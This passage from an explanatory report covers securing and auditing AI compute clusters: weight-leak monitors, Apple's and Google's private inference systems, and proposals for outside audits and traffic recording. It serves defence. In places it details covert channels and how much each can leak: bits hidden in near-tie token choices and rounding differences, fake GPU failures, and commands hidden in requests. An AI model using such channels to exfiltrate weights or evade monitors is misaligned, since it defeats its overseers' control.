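so the score has no tendency to grow. Four suspicious answers in a row would raise it to 1,093. The alarm sounds at 200, and a theorem in probability limits the chance that an honest server ever gets there to 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest rate gives an overall limit of 1%. This holds only while the prompts and the serving software stay similar to those used for calibration.

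The monitor caught every simulated leak by an intruder who lacked the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers across the four models. An intruder who knew the seed could hide bits only in near ties, where mismatches also occur without an intruder. On one model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues never detected this kind of leak within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a 128-bit key would fit into about 4,200 tokens, or nine answers of 500 tokens. The method can make stealing a large model very slow, but an intruder can still leak small secrets.

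### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

None of these tests stops an operator from reading prompts. Apple tried to address this with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 for requests too large for the AI models on its phones and computers. The servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced version of its operating system.

Apple left the usual remote administration tools off the servers. Its staff have no remote shell, which would let them run programs on a server from another machine, and no tool for debugging a live server. The servers can send out only the kinds of log entry that Apple defined in advance. Apple calls this "no privileged runtime access". The software must also delete a user's data after returning the answer.

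Before sending a request to Apple's servers, the user's device checks a signed report of the software running on them. It compares the measurements in the report with those in a transparency log, a shared append-only record in which outsiders can detect deleted or altered entries. The device encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it. If Apple or an intruder put an unlisted version on a server, the device would refuse to use that server. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

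Apple promised to publish the software images for outside inspection within 90 days of listing them. In October 2024 it released a tool that lets researchers run the software on a Mac, published the source code of some components, and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Under this design, an intruder can't secretly give one server special software, but approved software can still have flaws.

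Users still depend heavily on Apple, which makes the chips, signs the server software and writes the phone program that does the checking. A phone update could in principle weaken that check. The system still improves on an ordinary privacy promise because Apple would have to change software that many researchers can examine.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, with protected hardware and encrypted connections meant to keep Google's staff from reading requests. NCC Group, the consultancy that reviewed AWS's Nitro design, assessed the system for Google between April and September 2025.

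The reviewers found that timing differences in the relay that hides users' addresses could identify a user under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. The reviewers also found three problems in the attestation software that could let an attacker interrupt the service, and Google said it was working on fixes. They judged the design favourably overall, with one large exception. It protects users' data from outsiders and unexpected processing unless Google as a whole decides otherwise.

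That exception would cover a deliberate change by the company or its compliance with a government order. It is much narrower than having to trust every administrator, but that helps little if the user regards Google itself as the threat.

Both systems mainly serve their makers' own products, so a business that rents an endpoint for its agents usually has to arrange something similar itself. The business should find out where the encrypted connection ends. If the connection ends at an ordinary gateway, whoever runs the gateway can read and change the requests, however well the provider protects the GPUs behind it.

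## What would an outside audit of a whole cluster involve?

An operator that audits its own cluster looks for intruders, careless staff and mistakes. It can rely on its own security team and read anything on the machines. An outside auditor also has to consider that the operator may be hiding something, or that an intruder has deceived it into passing on false records. For server 217, the operator could compare four logs with its repair tickets. An outsider would also have to ask who administers the systems that keep those logs, and whether somebody wrote the ticket afterwards.

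Most of the detailed proposals for auditing a whole cluster come from research on international AI agreements, in which one country would check that another was keeping its promises. They assume a dishonest operator with a government's resources, which is a harder case than most commercial audits face. However, they focus mainly on detecting hidden workloads, and an intruder can also have unauthorised control through a stolen password that nobody has used yet.

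*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an auditor has to confirm that the declared workloads are what the operator claims and follow the rules, that the known clusters run nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. The paper proposes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The paper draws on interviews with 18 experts, but it is a working paper without formal peer review, and many of the proposed devices do not exist yet.

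### What an auditor needs to see

Each step of an audit requires access that could harm the operator if the auditor misused it or lost the information.

| Step | Access the auditor needs | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of devices and links | The building, purchase records and switch settings | The cluster's size and layout |
| List of everyone able to take control | Account lists, contracts and staff | Whom to bribe or deceive |
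| Attestation | Permission to question each component | Firmware versions with known flaws |
| Traffic records | Taps on every outside link | Users' requests and the model's answers |
| Physical inspection | The halls, the racks and some opened servers | Hardware designs, and a chance to tamper |
| Unannounced tests | Entry or a live connection at short notice | How quickly the operator notices an attack |

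The auditor's own equipment is also a risk, because someone could build a hidden spying or sabotage function into it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design. The operator would scan the devices, take apart a random sample and limit what the rest can send out.

One proposal for auditing secret data such as model weights is a small "trusted cluster". The auditor supplies and guards its computers, while the operator supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the room. This lets the auditor test a model without taking a copy away.

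An audit also gives more people access to the cluster. The auditor's accounts should be read-only, expire when the work ends, and appear on the audit's own list of people who can reach the machines.

### Counting devices and tracing links

Inspectors could begin the inventory with existing methods. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They argue more generally that physical access can often replace technical checks that aren't ready.

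Links are harder to check than chips because no ordinary component can detect every connection in the cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server's processor can detect only its own connections, and a switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. Management software covers more of the cluster, but the operator runs it. An auditor can collect the switches' reports and check that every link appears at both ends. A mobile modem hidden in a server's USB port would not appear in those reports, so someone also has to inspect the racks.

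O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways in which chips might eventually control their own links. In a "fixed set", each chip exchanges data at high speed only with a group chosen in advance. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks its neighbours' cryptographic identities and connects to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator or another trusted body could change. Either method would make it harder to attach undeclared GPUs, but a few compromised chips could connect two permitted groups. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, and how to admit replacements securely is still an open question.

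### Finding everyone who can take control

The auditor should compile the list of people from several sources, because each one leaves somebody out. A BMC's account list doesn't show who knows the passwords. The company's central login system may omit accounts that exist only on the BMCs, and a contract won't list an account that an engineer forgot to remove.

Employees may know things that the records leave out. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's claims to the auditor, so that they can recognise false ones. Employees would also meet the auditors regularly in person, which would make them harder to silence, and could be rewarded for reporting problems. Interviews might reveal contradictions between people's accounts. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree on a narrow range of questions beforehand.

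These methods need little new technology, so they could start soonest. They work best for uncovering a secret that many people have to keep, such as a large undeclared training run. They are much weaker at catching a former contractor with an old password, because that person needs no accomplices.

### Attestation, meters and licences

The auditor should request attestation reports directly from every component that supports them and list the components that don't. Even a genuine report is only part of the evidence.

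Future chips could also report how much work they have done. In O'Gara and colleagues' "compute accounting", a meter in the chip counts something such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the total with its private key. The auditor adds up the totals and compares them with the declared jobs. For example, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If declared jobs explain 6.8 million and idle time or repairs another 0.3 million, then

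*7.2 million − 6.8 million − 0.3 million = 100,000 GPU-hours*

remain unexplained, enough to run about 139 GPUs all month. The gap would show that somebody had used the machines, whether that was the operator or an intruder.

The calculation can't be more reliable than the meters. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that were found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for confidential computing and root of trust. Manufacturers often can't repair hardware flaws after production. Replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so any design that needs new chips will take years to reach most clusters.

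"Offline licensing" goes further than measurement. A licensing body signs a licence file that permits one chip to do a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file contains the chip's device number, and rejects any licence older than the last one it used. Once the chip has done the permitted amount of work, it slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

Licensing would give an outside body the power to stop the cluster, so an audit of who controls it would have to examine that body too. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a few of the operator's own chips approve the licences. The auditor monitors those chips' communications and learns of every licence, but can't refuse one.

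### Recording all traffic at the cluster's edge

Records of a cluster's traffic usually come from equipment that the operator controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device that would record everything crossing the cluster's outside links without needing a processor that both the operator and the auditor trust. The researchers have not yet built the device.

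The device would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming connections. It hashes the traffic's contents in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator stores the contents. Later the auditor picks some hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that it gives the same output. If somebody used the cluster for a hidden job and sent out the results, the operator would have no declared job to match those hashes.

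The auditor needs to check only a sample. If 0.1% of the records are false and the auditor picks 3,200 at random, the chance of finding at least one is

*1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%*

That is good protection against a large hidden workload. A single unauthorised command among billions of records would almost certainly escape such a sample.

The operator and the auditor check each other with optical splitters, which are passive parts that copy the light in one fibre into a second fibre. The operator uses one to confirm that only hashes reach the auditor, and the auditor uses another to confirm that the operator's equipment has not changed the hashes.

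Hashing the contents would not reveal a message hidden elsewhere, for instance in the choice of port numbers or the gaps between packets. The device therefore replaces such free choices with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. They then reveal both and combine them bit by bit with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the bits differ:

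*1011 XOR 0110 = 1101*

Neither side can steer the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other one.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that the cluster sends every token separately, in a message of 200 bytes:

*100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second*

That is about 1,260 petabytes a year. Enough disks to hold it would cost around €22.5 million, estimated at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The size estimate is deliberately high, since compression and longer messages could shrink the record by several orders of magnitude.

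Longer messages would also protect users. A one-token message has only about 200,000 possible contents, so the auditor could hash them all and identify the token by matching its hash. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per message, or a single hash covering a longer stretch of traffic.

The hashing looks feasible with current hardware. The paper estimates that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could use about 13% of its circuits to hash 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 this cluster would send. Rewriting the packets at that speed is less certain. The paper's simulation handled only 39 megabits per second, although other researchers have built similar equipment that runs at 100 gigabits per second.

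Some data could still leak after a rerun, because small rounding differences leave room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers. On a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate of more than 200 days in the earlier work on weight theft assumed far less text. Making the models' calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have released software to do it.

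An attacker could also send messages by faking GPU failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of that size. The attacker could send about 13 bits per fake failure by choosing the token at which an answer breaks off. Ten fake failures would be enough to send a 128-bit key, and at the normal rate ten failures happen every two and a half hours.

The design does not stop anybody from hiding messages in traffic entering the cluster, which matters more for remote control. An intruder could put a command in what looks like a user's request. The device would hash the request, but the auditor would have to know which request to ask about.

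The method also assumes that the device records traffic on every link. On a cluster like Lambda's, the management network and the emergency network's backup internet connection would need recording too. Even then, a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power cables would bypass the device.

Taps inside the cluster, on the links between servers or chips, could reveal a hidden job even if its results never left the cluster. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. Taps farther from the chips, such as those between racks, would be easier to install but would miss some traffic.

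### Inspecting the building

Aarne proposes linking attestation to evidence about the building by giving outsiders access to tamper-evident cameras and reliable records of who entered. A report from a GPU could then come with evidence that the GPU was in the expected hall and that nobody had opened its server. This would help against physical attacks such as TEE.fail, and against someone using a stolen key to sign reports from a machine elsewhere.

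Aarne thinks companies might want such a system for commercial reasons, because they could show customers and regulators at any moment that they met their security requirements. They could also prove something about a model, such as its general architecture, without revealing its weights. The idea is still a direction for research, as he presented it in a short talk without a detailed design, costs or test results.

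During a visit, inspectors would compare the cables with the inventory, look for unlisted equipment and open a sample of servers. As with motherboards, a small sample can easily miss a change made to only a few of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator's staff accompany the inspectors throughout, as host-country staff do in nuclear arms control inspections.

An auditor can use power meters to check a cluster without relying on the GPUs' own reports. If the cluster uses more electricity than its declared jobs should need, something else may be running. The method is imprecise because the auditor has to estimate how much power each job should use. If the estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs were off by 2%, around 2,000 GPUs could be doing undeclared work undetected. Power meters also can't detect an intruder who has a password but isn't running anything.

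### Testing without warning

An operator that knows the date of an inspection can disconnect a cable or disable an account for the day. The auditor should therefore choose some dates and servers at random, and ask for fresh attestation reports and account lists on the spot.

The auditor can also test whether the operator notices unauthorised control. With written permission from a senior manager, a tester logs in to the BMC on a spare server and restarts the server at a time the security team doesn't know. The auditor then checks whether the login appears in the session log, whether the switch recorded the restart and whether anyone asked about it. Even if the team detects 20 out of 20 such tests, it could still be missing up to about 14% of similar events, at the 95% confidence level. The tests also can't show how well the team would detect methods the testers didn't try.

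### Four levels of assurance

The less the auditor trusts the company, the more of this an audit needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers. The levels cover a company's safety and security as a whole, and the third column of the table applies them to control of a cluster.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it would involve for a cluster | What it could miss |
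|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Reading access policies and interviewing key staff | Differences between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; about $1 million or more | Checking samples of logs, accounts and past incidents | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system, continuous monitoring and accounting for GPU use | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware suppliers |
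| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, destructive tests of sample parts and unannounced visits by separate teams | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues call these costs rough estimates. The disks needed to store a full traffic record could alone cost more than a year of auditing at the highest level, unless the operator shrank the record first.

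In January 2026 the paper considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models and could gain from a bigger market for audits, though the paper states plainly what each level would miss.

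AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. An audit at this level could be enough to find a forgotten support account at an honest operator, because its staff would help with the search. It is less suitable if an intruder has falsified the logs the auditor samples. The auditor would then need some of the independent evidence used at the higher levels, even though the operator had done nothing wrong.

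### Government rules and the NIST draft

Some government rules on large AI models require developers to report how much computing they used. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order that required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A government could learn from such a report how large a training run was, but not who else had been able to stop or change it.

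Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft deals with security more directly, but it does not require anyone to commission an audit. Private companies can follow it voluntarily, and NIST intends it as groundwork for later guidelines. NIST accepted comments on this first version until 25 September 2026. According to the draft, no established standards exist specifically for AI data centre security.

Among Guo and Tomlinson's proposals, "verification-by-design" comes closest to an outside audit. Operators would build testing and monitoring into a data centre from the start, and the continuous results would give users and exporters a reason to trust the data centre. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend that operators log requests to models together with the answers, have a person give final approval for critical actions, and adopt "zero trust", under which the system keeps checking the identity and permissions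 of every user and device, even inside the network.

The draft names access through BMCs as a threat, but its recommendations chapter never mentions BMCs or out-of-band networks. Zero trust should cover them in principle, but the draft doesn't explain how to apply it to a controller with a shared password and its own network. An auditor who used the draft as a checklist would have to add the BMC accounts and the management links. They would also have to add most of the physical inspection, because the building is outside the draft's scope.
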